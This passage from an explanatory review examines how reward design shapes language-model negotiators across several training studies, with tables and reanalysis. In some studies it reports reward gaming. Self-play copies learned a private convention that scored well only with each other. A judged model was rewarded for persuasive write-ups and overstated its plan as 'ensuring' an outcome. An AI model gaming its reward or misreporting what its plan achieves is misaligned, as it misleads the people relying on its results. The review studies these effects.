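After negotiating, people rated their satisfaction with the outcome and how much they liked their opponent, each on a five-point scale. They gave fair agents much higher ratings on both, though the best-rated selfish agent, which was trained against a selfish partner, came close. The ratings include failed negotiations, so the other selfish agents' low ratings partly reflect people who had just earned nothing. Still, people earned at least as many points with the best-rated selfish agent as with the fair ones and didn't like it more, which suggests they responded to how the agent bargained as well as to what they got.

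Chawla and colleagues suggest that a self-interested negotiator should train against many kinds of partner and learn when each will concede. They tried this, but training became unstable once the partner was no longer fixed. They suspect that Deal or No Deal conversations are too short for an agent to work out what kind of partner it has.

### Teaching the partner to object

A less drastic way to improve the partner is to add to its training data whenever the learner does something new. In *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*, Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) wanted agents that pursue their own interest and also reach Pareto-efficient deals. They kept the own-payoff reward and tried to get Pareto-efficient deals by improving how the partner reacts.

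Kwon and colleagues' agents exchange structured moves (propose, insist, agree, disagree and end) instead of free text. While the learner trains, the partner model calculates how likely it would have been to make each of the learner's moves itself. The conversations with the least likely moves count as the most novel, and in the 500 most novel, an expert takes over the partner's side and finishes the negotiation. The researchers add these continuations to the partner's training data, retrain it and let the learner continue. If the learner starts repeating the same greedy demand, the partner can learn to refuse or end the talks, so the demand stops earning the learner a reward.

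In the experiments, the expert was another model, trained on the full human dataset. The learner and its partner started from a deliberately poor subset with repetitive dialogues and too many agreements. This made the test fairly artificial. When the starting data were better, picking conversations at random worked better than picking novel ones.

Against the simulated expert, plain reinforcement learning produced the largest advantage over the partner (own points minus the partner's) but the lowest rates of agreement and Pareto-efficient deals. Imitation, alone or alternated with reinforcement learning, produced the smallest advantages but the highest rates of both. The new method kept much of plain reinforcement learning's advantage and reached agreement and Pareto-efficient deals more often.

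The deals did not become much more valuable in total. Only 4% of the new agent's negotiations reached the highest joint score, compared with 3% for plain reinforcement learning, 6% for the alternating method and 7% for imitation alone. In one printed scenario, the new agent secured a 9–2 deal, which is Pareto-efficient but worth 2 points less in total than the 7–6 deal reached by the agent trained with the alternating method. The agent trained with plain reinforcement learning repeatedly demanded the entire pool, and both sides got zero.

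Kwon and colleagues then had 101 people negotiate with all of the agents. The pattern was similar, except that every agent, including the expert, scored fewer points on average than the people did. The people bargained harder than the negotiators in the dataset. They rated the new agent and the alternating one as the fairest and most effective, and said they would let either represent them, but they also thought the new agent gave in somewhat too easily.

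Kwon and colleagues also rewarded efficiency directly, adding a bonus of 1 to the learner's reward whenever the final deal was Pareto-efficient. They tried this with the learner's own payoff on its usual scale of 0 to 10 and again with it rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Agreement rose, but the share of deals that were Pareto-efficient fell. They suggest that an all-or-nothing bonus gives the learner too little guidance, since a deal that narrowly misses efficiency earns no bonus, just like a terrible one. Agreement may have risen because a negotiator can collect the bonus only by closing a deal. A better-designed bonus might have done more to improve the deals themselves.

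When the learner itself studied the expert's continuations, it compromised more than when it encountered the expert only through its partner. It had a smaller advantage and reached more Pareto-efficient deals.

### When a bad deal and a sensible walk-away both score zero

Failing to agree is at best a draw in Deal or No Deal, but in price haggling, walking away is sometimes the right result. No price suited both sides in about 35% of the scenarios that Bergemann and colleagues generated, so their negotiators had to learn when to walk away as well as how to reach a deal.

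They trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, first by imitation and then by GRPO against a frozen GPT-4.1. The reward for a finished negotiation was

R = 0.5 × valid messages + 0.5 × working commands + 0.5 × consistency + share of the gain

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The consistency part is reduced if the negotiator accepts a worse offer than one it had refused, or proposes terms worse than those its partner had already rejected. The last part is the fraction of the difference between the two price limits that the negotiator captures. It is zero if there is no deal or if the negotiator accepts a deal that leaves it worse off than no deal.

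Suppose a seller with a minimum price of $60 gets a final offer of $55. Accepting would lose it $5 and refusing would lose it nothing, but if everything else is in order, the reward is 1.5 either way. If half the dialogues in a GRPO group end in refusal and half in a sale at $55, every advantage is zero, so the group gives the model no training signal to prefer refusing.

Bergemann and colleagues tested each model before training, after imitation and after reinforcement learning. At each stage, the model negotiated as buyer and as seller against GPT-4.1 and against OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not a training partner. Each test used 400 scenarios in which a good deal existed and 400 in which none did. The figures below cover the good-deal scenarios against GPT-4.1. Each cell gives the agreement rate, then the model's share of the gain in completed deals, and in brackets the product of the two,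 which is roughly the model's average share when failed negotiations count as zero.

| Model and role | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | 70%, 22% (16%) | 86%, 41% (35%) | 70%, 20% (14%) |
| 8B seller | 80%, 33% (26%) | 70%, 61% (43%) | 78%, 32% (25%) |
| 14B buyer | 97%, 23% (23%) | 72%, 45% (32%) | 96%, 22% (21%) |
| 14B seller | 97%, 39% (38%) | 49%, 58% (29%) | 99%, 40% (40%) |

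Imitation made the models more selective. They captured far more of the gain from each deal and, except for the 8B buyer, closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then reversed nearly all of these changes. The results against o3-mini were similar.

The 8B seller also became worse at recognising when there was no acceptable price. With GPT-4.1, it agreed to a losing deal in 4% of these scenarios before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% again after reinforcement learning. With o3-mini, the rate ended at 6.5%, higher than before any training. The 14B sellers stayed at or below 0.25% throughout, so the larger model seems to have kept to its price limits without help from the reward.

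Bergemann and colleagues attribute both changes to the reward. Only a deal can earn anything from the last part of the reward, so reinforcement learning pushes the model to close. This fits the sales made at a loss. It also fits the 14B seller, which was refusing half of the good deals after imitation and gained by closing more.

This explanation fits the other three rows less well. The figure in brackets is approximately the average value of the last part of the reward in these scenarios, and reinforcement learning lowered it for those models. The 8B buyer even closed fewer deals than before, so something else must have contributed. The three parts for format and consistency are together worth up to 1.5 points, more than the whole share of the gain, and an agent that haggles less has fewer chances to lose those points. A conversation that exceeded the model's context limit received a total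 reward of zero, which also favours short negotiations. Bergemann and colleagues call their study a pilot and used a single reward formula throughout, so the results can't separate these explanations.

A model can close deals without giving up its share of the gain. In the same paper, five large models from 2025 played 15,000 negotiations with one another. Among buyers, OpenAI's o3 conceded the most slowly and had both the largest share of the gain, 47%, and the highest agreement rate, 98%. Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded the fastest and had the smallest share, 24%, and the lowest agreement rate, 86%. The comparison doesn't establish that fast concessions cause failures, since the models differ in many ways and Gemini-2.5-Flash did much better as a seller. But o3's results show that when a training method raises the agreement rate by lowering the model's share, that trade-off is avoidable.

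As a remedy, Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for any deal beyond the negotiator's own price limit. With a penalty of 0.5, for instance, the $55 sale would score 1.0 and the refusal 1.5. In the evenly divided group, their advantages would become −1 and +1. They also suggest training against several opponents, and teaching a model to respect its limit before rewarding it for a larger share.

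The penalty leaves the score for walking away at zero, which is correct when the outside option is worth nothing. The mistake was to give a losing deal the same score. The penalty should reduce losing deals, but it can't be expected to restore the larger shares that the models had after imitation, because the models lost those shares in scenarios where a profitable deal was available.

A joint-payoff reward would change this problem but not remove it. If the buyer's limit is $50 and the seller's is $60, any sale has a joint payoff of −$10, so a program that records negative payoffs will score every such sale below walking away. But if the buyer's limit is $100, a sale at $50 costs the seller $10 and gives the buyer $50. The joint payoff is $40, so a fully joint reward is higher for the sale than for walking away, even though the seller loses money. At λ = 0.5, the seller's reward is still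 $15. A trainer who adds the partner's payoff to the reward therefore has a greater need for a separate penalty for crossing the negotiator's own limit.

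## Language models trained on joint payoff

Liao and colleagues made the comparison missing from the fairness experiments by training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on Deal or No Deal at λ = 0, λ = 1 and λ = −1. In each of up to ten rounds, the model played 500 games against itself and was then trained to imitate the transcripts with above-average scores.

GPT-3.5 was the most capable model that the public could fine-tune at the time, and it was bad at this game. Two untrained copies reached a valid agreement in only 6.8% of games, partly because they invented items or lost track of their own point values. (Two open-weight models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, scored above zero too rarely to improve even in the first round.)

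Training greatly raised the average reward under both objectives. Liao and colleagues also tested the models in 1,175 games with a vetted group of online workers.

| Average reward before and after training | λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Against a copy | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
| With people | 0.8 → 4.9 | 4.6 → 11.6 |

The untrained model did much better with people at λ = 1 than at λ = 0. People in the λ = 1 games earned money for the joint payoff, so they had a reason to help the model when it made mistakes, for example by suggesting what to propose.

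### The two rewards on one scale

The λ = 0 column shows one player's points, while the λ = 1 column shows both players' combined points. Doubling the self-play scores at λ = 0 puts them on the joint scale.

Liao and colleagues report enough other scores to repeat this comparison from several starting points. They tested GPT-4 without training it. They also had GPT-3.5 imitate successful games before any self-play, using either 300 games between people or a similar number between two copies of GPT-4. The table gives the best score from three later rounds for those GPT-3.5 models.

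| Joint points per game in self-play, failures counted as zero | Own-payoff reward | Joint-payoff reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, untrained | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4, untrained | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| GPT-3.5 after self-play | 11.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 after imitating GPT-4, then self-play | 11.6 | 11.4 |
| GPT-3.5 after imitating people, then self-play | 12.4 | Not tested |

The choice of reward made little difference to these totals. The joint reward produced a total 0.5 points higher than the self-interested reward when the model learned from self-play alone, and 0.2 points lower when it started from GPT-4's dialogues. The model with the highest total started from human dialogues and then trained only on its own payoff.

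After ten rounds, the own-payoff model reached agreement with its copy in 96.4% of games and the joint-payoff model in 91.0%. Dividing each model's total by its agreement rate gives about 12.0 joint points per deal for the own-payoff model and 13.3 for the joint-payoff model, where the highest possible average is 15. The joint reward therefore seems to have produced deals worth about 10% more, but more frequent failures to agree cancelled over half of that advantage. A person whose negotiator faced a copy of itself would have averaged 6.05 points per game under the joint reward and 5.8 under the own-payoff reward.

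These per-deal figures are approximate because the scores and agreement rates may come from different rounds. Liao and colleagues report the agreement rates for the tenth round, but describe 5.8 and 12.1 as the highest scores that training achieved. If those scores came from earlier rounds, the tenth-round deals were worth somewhat less than 12.0 and 13.3.

### Efficient with a copy, less so with people

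Models trained on the joint reward also reach Pareto-efficient outcomes more often, at least in self-play. The last row of the next table gives the number of efficient outcomes divided by the number of agreements.

| After ten rounds | Own payoff, with a copy | Joint payoff, with a copy | Own payoff, with people | Joint payoff, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 96.4% | 91.0% | 76.5% | 64.0% |
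| Pareto-efficient, share of all games | 46.0% | 89.6% | 49.0% | 38.0% |
| Pareto-efficient, share of deals | 48% | 98% | 64% | 59% |

This comparison is fair only if "efficient" means the same thing in every column. Liao and colleagues use a single definition, under which an outcome is efficient if neither player's score can improve without reducing the other's. At λ = 1 both players receive the same reward, so if "score" meant reward, only deals with the highest joint payoff would be efficient.

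The efficiency figures must refer to each player's item points under both objectives. If 89.6% of games had reached the highest joint payoff, which averages 15, the model would have averaged at least about 13.0, even if every other game had offered the maximum of 19 points and ended with nothing. Its best average was 12.1.

Efficiency is a loose standard, since almost every deal between copies of a model trained on joint payoff was efficient, yet the deals fell about 1.7 points short of the highest average total.

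The joint-payoff model lost its lead when it played with people, with 38.0% of its games ending efficiently, compared with 49.0% for the own-payoff model. The printed percentages are consistent with about 50 games each (39 of 51 is 76.5%, and 32 of 50 is 64.0%), and on samples that small, the 11-point difference is only about one standard error. But the joint-payoff model's fall from 89.6% with a copy of itself to 38.0% with people is far too large to be chance.

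The joint-payoff model's 11.6 points with people and its 64.0% agreement rate cannot come from the same round of self-play. Together they would imply 18.1 points per deal, far above the highest possible average. At 64% agreement, even perfect deals in typical games would have averaged only 9.6 points per game. Liao and colleagues say that the model's scores with people peaked and then declined before the tenth round, which explains the mismatch. Ten rounds of self-play were therefore too many for negotiating with people, and a model from an earlier round did better.

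The results of the two objectives can't be compared directly in the tests with people. The 4.9 points at λ = 0 are the model's alone, and doubling them to get a joint score would assume that the person did equally well. The people's incentives also differed. They earned 20 cents for each of their own points at λ = 0 and 10 cents for each joint point at λ = 1, so the joint-payoff model negotiated only with people who had the same objective.

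### What ten rounds taught the model

Liao and colleagues attribute the improvement almost entirely to completing more games, not to better negotiation tactics. The own-payoff model's results are consistent with this, since its few deals before training were worth about 6 points to each side and its deals after training were worth the same. The joint-payoff model reached agreement about thirteen times as often after training, but the value of a deal also rose from roughly 10 points to 13, so the deals themselves improved somewhat.

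Part of the gain in agreement came from better rule-following. Before training, the joint-payoff copies made format errors in 56% of games, and 22% of games ended because a player made five errors in a row. The figures for the own-payoff copies were 14% and 1%. After training, format errors occurred in fewer than 1% of games.

Agreement came first because of the selection rule. When the average reward is 0.4, any deal that earns a player even 1 point is above average, so the first round trains the model to imitate almost every successful game, however good or bad the deal. The rule begins to separate good deals from mediocre ones only once most games succeed.

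From then on, the two rewards select different transcripts. Suppose players average 5.8 points each and that Ana and Ben, from the earlier example, reach their 9–5 deal. At λ = 0, only Ana's side of the conversation is above average, so the model learns to bargain as she did. At λ = 1, both sides have a reward of 14, so the model imitates both, including Ben's, which got 5. It would also imitate Ana giving Ben the book for nothing in return, since that division is worth 12 points in total and the average total is 11.6. The λ = 1 scores record only the total, so it is impossible to tell from them whether this happened often.

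The conversations changed as one would expect if the models had a reason to be candid. Under the joint reward, they grew much longer over the ten rounds, and the models often told each other their exact point values. The vocabulary held steady or grew. Under the own-payoff reward, the conversations and vocabulary shrank. Liao and colleagues suggest that long arguments tended to break down and end without a deal, so the selection rule removed them.

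Candour is the most likely source of the extra value per deal, but the reward may not be the only cause, because Liao and colleagues also changed the instructions to match each objective. At λ = 0 they told the model to maximise its own points and to push back on unsatisfactory suggestions. Before any training, when the instructions were the only difference, about 85% of the joint-payoff copies' deals were efficient, compared with 32% for the own-payoff copies. Each percentage is based on about 34 deals, if the untrained models also played 500 games, and the early joint-payoff deals were no more valuable in total. Still, much of the difference in efficiency existed before training. Training the model on one objective with the other's instructions would show how much the reward contributes.

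### A negative weight and a private convention

At λ = −1, one copy's gain is always the other's loss, so the average reward is zero whatever they do. Too few games produced a positive score to learn from, so Liao and colleagues relaxed the selection rule to include games that ended in a valid agreement with a score of zero.

The copies then reached agreement more often, but by a method that works only when both players use it. Each learned to enter the items that the *other* player should receive. If two copies agree that one takes the books and the other takes the rest, and each enters the other's share, the entries still add up to the whole pool and the program accepts them. But a person or another model enters their own share, so the entries conflict. In preliminary games with people, the model failed to reach agreement about 95% of the time. It did not improve against GPT-4 in 100 games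 per round.

The model never learned to bargain at λ = −1, so this failure is little evidence of how a spiteful negotiator would bargain. But it shows how copies can raise their scores through a convention that no one else shares. The joint-payoff copies may have had a milder form of the same problem. Reciting point values and adding them up works well when the partner does the same, but a person who skims a long message may enter the wrong items. Liao and colleagues attribute some, but not all, of the failures with people to human error.

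### A judge's score for the common solution

*Learning to Negotiate* applies a shared reward to moral dilemmas, which, unlike Deal or No Deal, have no known payoff for each side. Its researchers generated 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that always wants the cheapest option and one that wants to spend heavily on quality. Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B play the personas in each pair. One copy learns, and the other is a frozen copy of the model at that point in training.

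The copies have up to seven turns to agree on a plan, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judges whether they have. If so, the learning copy writes up the plan and GPT-4o-mini scores it from 0 to 5. A failed negotiation scores 0. GRPO then trains the model on its turns in the dialogue, not on the write-up, so that it learns to negotiate better and not just to summarise well.

The score measures "Collective Agency", the researchers' own concept, which combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. The researchers tried to reward value creation by instructing the judge, in the rubric, to favour a synthesis in which everyone gains over a compromise in which everyone loses a little. But the judge has no figures for what either persona gained and must infer this from a persuasive description by one of the negotiators. An appeal to everyone's growth and wellbeing could therefore raise the score without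 making the plan better for either side.

The treatment of failures also pushes the model strongly toward agreement. Suppose that in a group of eight dialogues one fails, three score 4 and four score 5. The advantages are about −2.5, 0 and +0.6, so the model learns mostly to avoid the failure. If none fails and the group splits evenly between 4 and 5, the advantages are −1 and +1, and the update depends entirely on the quality of the plan.

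Agreement on test dilemmas rose from about 91% to 97%, and the copies needed 1.9 rounds to agree instead of 2.3. The average score rose from about 3.6 to 4.7. The best dialogue in each group already scored near 5 early in training, while the worst rose from about 1.6 to 3.9, so the model mainly learned to avoid poor results.

A different judge, GPT-5.2, then compared the trained model's solutions with the original model's. It preferred the trained model's handling of the conflict in 57% to 63% of its consistent verdicts, depending on how the models generated their text. A third model, trained on Collective Agency without negotiating, won only about 40% of its comparisons with the original. Negotiation practice therefore seems to have helped in a way that the scoring concept alone did not, although the two trained models also differed in their training data and the source of their scores.

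The two judges often disagreed about individual solutions. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 of them with the same rubric, it gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini in only 28% of cases, and the correlation was 0.24. The researchers argue that GRPO needs only the ranking of solutions, and that GPT-5.2's average score rose with GPT-4o-mini's. But the average rose only from 3.42 for solutions that GPT-4o-mini had scored 4 to 3.58 for those it had scored 5. The check also pooled solutions to different dilemmas, whereas GRPO ranks solutions to the same dilemma.

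One published example shows the difficulty. A therapist's client confesses to a crime for which an innocent person is in prison. One persona wants to protect confidentiality and the other wants justice. The trained model proposes to guide the client towards confessing voluntarily, which serves both personas if the client agrees. If the client refuses, the confession stays confidential and the innocent person stays in prison. GPT-5.2 preferred this plan to the original model's, which it criticised for overpromising that the innocent person would go free. However, the trained model also wrote that its approach "ensures" that outcome.

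The researchers acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise, and that they did not measure how well the solutions met each side's aims. Their test for agreement excludes a persona that gives in unwillingly, but a model that gives in graciously would pass. The experiment is good evidence that a shared score can teach copies of a model to agree on plans that another judge tends to favor, but not that both sides got more of what they wanted.

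### Paying for the relationship as well as the goal

*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) explicitly rewards goodwill. It uses Sotopia, a set of role-plays where two characters with private goals negotiate, persuade or work together, and a language model grades each character afterwards. The reward averages three of these grades: how far the agent achieved its own goal, how well it maintained the relationship, and how much it learned from the conversation. The other character's success at its own goal is not part of the reward so, in the terms used here, the weight on the partner's payoff is zero, with a bonus for getting along.

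The method also scores individual messages. GPT-4o reads a finished conversation and rates how much each message contributed to each grade. Yu and colleagues train a reward model to predict these ratings from the conversation so far, then use it to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, one message at a time. This could help with trades, because a question that uncovers the partner's priorities can be rewarded even if the conversation later goes badly.

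The next table gives GPT-4o's average grades on the benchmark's 14 hardest scenarios, with a partner that had only learned by imitation.

| Training reward | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 6.76 | 2.49 | 3.37 |
| Goal | 7.21 | 2.49 | 4.94 |
| Relationship | 7.24 | 3.61 | 4.92 |
| Knowledge | 6.93 | 2.56 | 6.06 |
| Average of the three | 7.81 | 3.41 | 5.53 |

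Training on the relationship grade alone raised the goal grade as much as training on the goal grade did, and the combined reward did better than either. Training on the goal grade alone did not change the relationship grade, so an agent could pursue its own goal without harming the relationship. Yu and colleagues conclude that the extra grades capture useful social signals and make the reward model more robust.

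That could be right, since a partner who feels well treated may offer more. Or GPT-4o may give higher goal grades to agents that are pleasant to talk to. Grades from human raters provide some evidence for the second explanation. The raters also scored goal achievement for three of the trained models, including one from an earlier method, Sotopia-π, which combines imitation with training the model on its own successful conversations.

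| Model | GPT-4o's goal grade | Human goal grade |
|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Goal reward alone | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

People and GPT-4o both score the model trained on the goal reward about 0.4 points higher than Sotopia-π. Adding the relationship and knowledge grades to the reward raises GPT-4o's score by another 0.60 points, but the human score by only 0.09. The human ratings therefore support the order of the three models but not most of the extra gain from the combined reward, although Yu and colleagues take them as confirmation that their gains are genuine.

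They also replaced the judge and the partner with several other models, and the gains persisted. This makes it less likely that the agent exploits a quirk of GPT-4o, but it would not reveal a bias toward warmth that language-model judges share. Grading how well the partner met its goal, or counting both sides' points in the bargaining scenarios, would better test value creation. *SAVOIR* (2026), a later method for the same benchmark, changes how credit is divided among messages by using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing credit among contributors. It does not establish what the partner gained.

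### Between zero and one

Liao and colleagues did not test intermediate weights. A small literature search in October 2026 found no study that trains a language-model negotiator at several weights between 0 and 1 and analyses its strategies, though one may exist.

The closest studies vary something other than λ. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) gives language models graded social value orientations and estimates how often they take or pass at each step of a two-player game with alternating moves. This covers intermediate degrees of concern for the partner, but the players choose between two moves instead of negotiating. Yu and colleagues varied the weights on an agent's grades for goal, relationship and knowledge, and found that the choice of weights hardly affected performance. Because all three grades belong to the same agent, this result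 doesn't show how λ affects performance. Newer negotiators, such as those of Tabacof and Joglekar, are trained only on their own payoff.

Intermediate values would be worth testing because behaviour need not change in proportion to the weight. Under Liao and colleagues' selection rule, a small change in λ can admit a whole class of concessions to the training set. With players averaging 5.8 points each, Ben's side of the 9–5 deal enters when

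5 + 9λ > 5.8 × (1 + λ)

which means λ > 0.25. Ana's side of the 4–8 deal, in which she gives the book away for nothing, enters only above about 0.82. Between the two values the model would learn from a partner who accepted the smaller share of a very good trade, but not from one who made a gift. Those thresholds belong to this example and would shift as the average score rose. But a range in which training favours trades over gifts is exactly what a comparison of 0 with 1 cannot reveal.

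## What language models learn from their own payoff alone

If a model learns to logroll when its reward counts only its own payoff, a joint-payoff term is not necessary for logrolling. Anyone who claims that a joint-payoff term creates value therefore has to compare it with self-interested training. In Liao and colleagues' experiment, self-play at λ = 0 taught GPT-3.5 mainly to finish its games. In Chawla and colleagues' work, selfish agents reached more valuable deals than fair agents did. Four newer projects train language models at λ = 0 and examine how the models bargain afterwards, but only one reports the joint payoff directly.

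### Trading in Deal or No Deal

Jiang and colleagues train Qwen-2.5-7B, an Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters, on six negotiation games. Its partner is a frozen, untrained copy. In Deal or No Deal, the reward for a completed deal is

0.9^(τ − 1) × (own points ÷ 5)

where τ is the number of turns, so a quick deal earns more than a slow one. A failed negotiation earns zero.

In each of four rounds, the model holds 400 conversations. A second network learns from the logs to predict each message's eventual reward, and GRPO then trains the model to write messages with high predicted rewards. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 compared 300 pairs of conversations from before and after training, matched by scenario.

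| Behaviour in Deal or No Deal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Trades across item types | 72.3% | 80.3% |
| Uses what the partner said about its preferences | 82.7% | 91.3% |
| Claims every item of its most valuable type | 49.0% | 61.3% |
| Reveals its own item values | 71.3% | 57.0% |

Logrolling became more common even though the model was not rewarded for its partner's payoff. But the model was already trading in most conversations when training began, and the instructions told both sides to discuss which items they valued most and least before proposing anything.

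Liao and colleagues' joint-payoff model often told its partner its exact point values, whereas this self-interested model learned to gather more information and disclose less. That works well against a frozen partner, which keeps sharing its preferences even when it gets little information in return.

Jiang and colleagues print one scenario in full, with the same pool and values as the books-and-hat game. Before training, the model proposed to keep the books and balls and leave the partner the hat, for payoffs of 10 and 6. The partner swapped the labels in its reply and offered a division worth 4 points to the model and nothing to itself. The two then recalculated scores until they ran out of turns. After training, the model proposed to keep the books and one ball, and the partner accepted at once, for payoffs of 8 and 8.

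In this example, training taught the model to make an acceptable offer quickly and close the deal. It did not help the model find a more valuable trade, since each of its two proposals is worth 16 points in total.

The averages do not show how often the same thing happened elsewhere. The agreement rate in Deal or No Deal rose from 81% to about 87%. The model's own payoff also rose, even without the discount for time, but Jiang and colleagues do not report the partner's payoff.

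In their job-interview game, a recruiter and a candidate settle salary, holiday, workplace, company and position. The recruiter's reward is its own weighted score, with the same discount. After training, the recruiter made a targeted concession in 79.7% of conversations, up from 52.0%. This means it gave way on the issue the candidate contested and held the rest. Targeted concessions are not always trades. In the printed example, the candidate objects to a salary of 30 on a scale from 20 to 51, and the recruiter raises it to 45 in one step without asking for anything in return.

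### What else could produce the trades

Rewarding early messages for their later effects seems to matter. When Jiang and colleagues gave each message credit only for the reward on its own turn, the average score on new Deal or No Deal scenarios was 0.58, compared with 0.70 for the full method and 0.52 for the untrained model. In the job interview, the scores were 0.28, 0.35 and 0.25. In Craigslist price haggling, the two training methods were practically equal, at 0.54 and 0.55. This is the pattern one would expect if a question about preferences pays off several messages later in a game with trades and has less to contribute in a game about price. (CaSiNo doesn't fit, since the simpler method did just as well there.)

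Another of their games tests whether negotiators can find a good deal when both have reason to want it. Two stakeholders negotiate five aspects of a project, and both score highest with the first option on every issue, so that deal maximises the reward at any λ ≥ 0. However, the instructions tell each side that the other's preferences probably oppose its own.

Reaching the ideal deal in five turns would earn a discounted reward of 1.31, but the trained model averaged 0.65 on new scenarios. It missed much of the available value even though its own payoff already rewarded the ideal deal, and a joint-payoff term would have rewarded the same deal.

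A reward for agreement can still help a model that rarely agrees. KTO, one of the comparison methods, encourages every message from a conversation that ended in a deal, whatever the terms, and discourages the rest. It did worse than the own-payoff method in Deal or No Deal, at 0.56, but better in CaSiNo, at 0.54 against 0.45. The difference in CaSiNo was larger with Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller Meta model that scored only 0.02 there before training. The own-payoff method raised this to 0.06 and KTO to 0.23. The two methods differ in more than their rewards, but the result suggests that a model learns little from the size of its payoff when almost every negotiation fails.

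### Holding out for what matters

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* presents SocialRL, a method that trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on six games. The reward depends on own payoff, but in the three multi-issue games it does not rise in a straight line. If z is the player's own payoff as a fraction of the most it could get, the reward is

r = [σ((z − m) ÷ 0.2) − σ(−m ÷ 0.2)] ÷ [σ((1 − m) ÷ 0.2) − σ(−m ÷ 0.2)]

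where σ(u) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−u)). This S-shaped curve runs from 0 to 1 and is steepest at the reference point m. In Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo, m is normally the highest payoff the player could get from a deal that is Pareto-efficient and "envy-free", meaning that neither side would rather have the other's items. In the job interview, m comes from the deal that makes the worse-off side as well off as possible. The program needs the partner's values to work out m, but the reward never counts the partner's payoff, so this is still training at λ = 0.

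In the books-and-hat game, player A's reference point is the full 10 points, because leaving B only the hat is both efficient and envy-free.

| A's points | Reward in a straight line | S-shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

Suppose A can secure 8 points now or insist on 10 and risk ending with nothing. Insisting gives a higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time under the straight-line reward, compared with 53% under the S-shaped one. The S-shaped curve therefore builds in some of the resistance to yielding that went with good joint outcomes in the studies of people. SocialRL did not train the same model on a straight-line reward, so the curve's contribution is unknown.

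After training, the model conceded more selectively. An untrained CaSiNo player might ask for all three food packages and drop to one after a single refusal. The trained player insisted on at least two and conceded mainly on the supplies it needed least. The share of games in which it conceded too much fell from 17.3% to 13.6%. In a version trained only to imitate, that share rose to 29.4%.

In the job interview, a trained candidate secured its favourite workplace in about 70% of agreements, up from 39% before training. Rejections also rose from at most 3% of its actions to about 20%, and usually came with a counteroffer or an explanation of what was wrong with the offer.

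This looks like logrolling, but one side's behaviour isn't enough to tell. If one camper most needs food and the other most needs water, both benefit when the first keeps the food and gives up the water. If both most need food, the first camper is only taking a larger share. The researchers report the trained side's scores but not the partner's payoff or the joint payoff, and they don't identify the partner used in training. The trained model's own score rose from 0.583 to 0.656 in Deal or No Deal, from 0.476 to 0.503 in CaSiNo and from 0.479 to 0.594 in the job interview.

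### Better contracts or a larger share

Tabacof and Joglekar come closest to separating trades from claiming. They trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters, to negotiate as the seller over contracts with 7 to 10 terms. The reward is the seller's own payoff, from 0 to 1, minus small penalties, or −0.3 if the negotiation fails. They write the 0.3 as λ, but this is not the mixing weight, which is 0 throughout.

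They tested the sellers on 1,152 negotiations against two buyers that were not used in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The next table compares each trained seller with its untrained version only on scenarios where both reached a deal, so a change in the mix of scenarios cannot explain the differences. "Opposed terms" are those, like price, on which the two sides always want opposite things.

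| Seller | Seller's gain, opposed terms | Seller's gain, other terms | Buyer's change | Joint change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | +0.010 | +0.015 | −0.013 | +0.011, not significant |
| 4.5B | +0.006 | +0.018 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| 12B | +0.049 | +0.016 | −0.057 | +0.008, not significant |
| 31B | +0.062 | +0.016 | −0.072 | +0.005, not significant |
| 2.3B, triple learning rate | +0.015 | +0.019 | −0.011 | +0.023 |
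| 4.5B, triple learning rate | +0.037 | +0.051 | −0.055 | +0.033 |
| 12B, triple learning rate | +0.062 | +0.015 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31B, triple learning rate | +0.065 | +0.015 | −0.039 | +0.042 |

At the ordinary learning rate, the two larger sellers gained almost entirely at the buyer's expense. The 31B seller gained 0.078 per deal and its buyers lost 0.072. At triple that learning rate, the same seller gained 0.080 and its buyers lost 0.039, so about half of its gain was new value.

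The reward was identical in both cases. Whether self-interested training creates value can therefore depend on a setting that has nothing to do with the partner. A trainer who compared a joint reward at one learning rate with an own-payoff reward at another could easily credit the reward with an effect of the learning rate. (The runs also differed in length, 104 training steps against 56, and Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, so some of the contrast may be luck.)

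Dividing the seller's gain between opposed terms and other terms does not separate claiming from trading, as the figures for the 31B seller at the ordinary rate show. On the opposed terms, the seller gained 0.062 and the buyer lost 0.032 (found by subtracting the buyer's change on the other terms from its total change), so the pair gained 0.030. On the other terms, the seller gained 0.016 but the buyer lost 0.040, so the pair lost 0.024.

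This is possible because two sides that disagree about every term can still give the terms different weights. If the seller cares mostly about the price and the buyer mostly about the delivery date, the seller can get the price it wants and the buyer the date it wants.

One published message has the form of such a trade. The 12B seller, trained at the higher rate, is offered $40,000 for a car, less than it was seeking. It agrees to accept if the deal includes an annual service plan and accessories, whereas the prompted sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' car sale gave free gifts.

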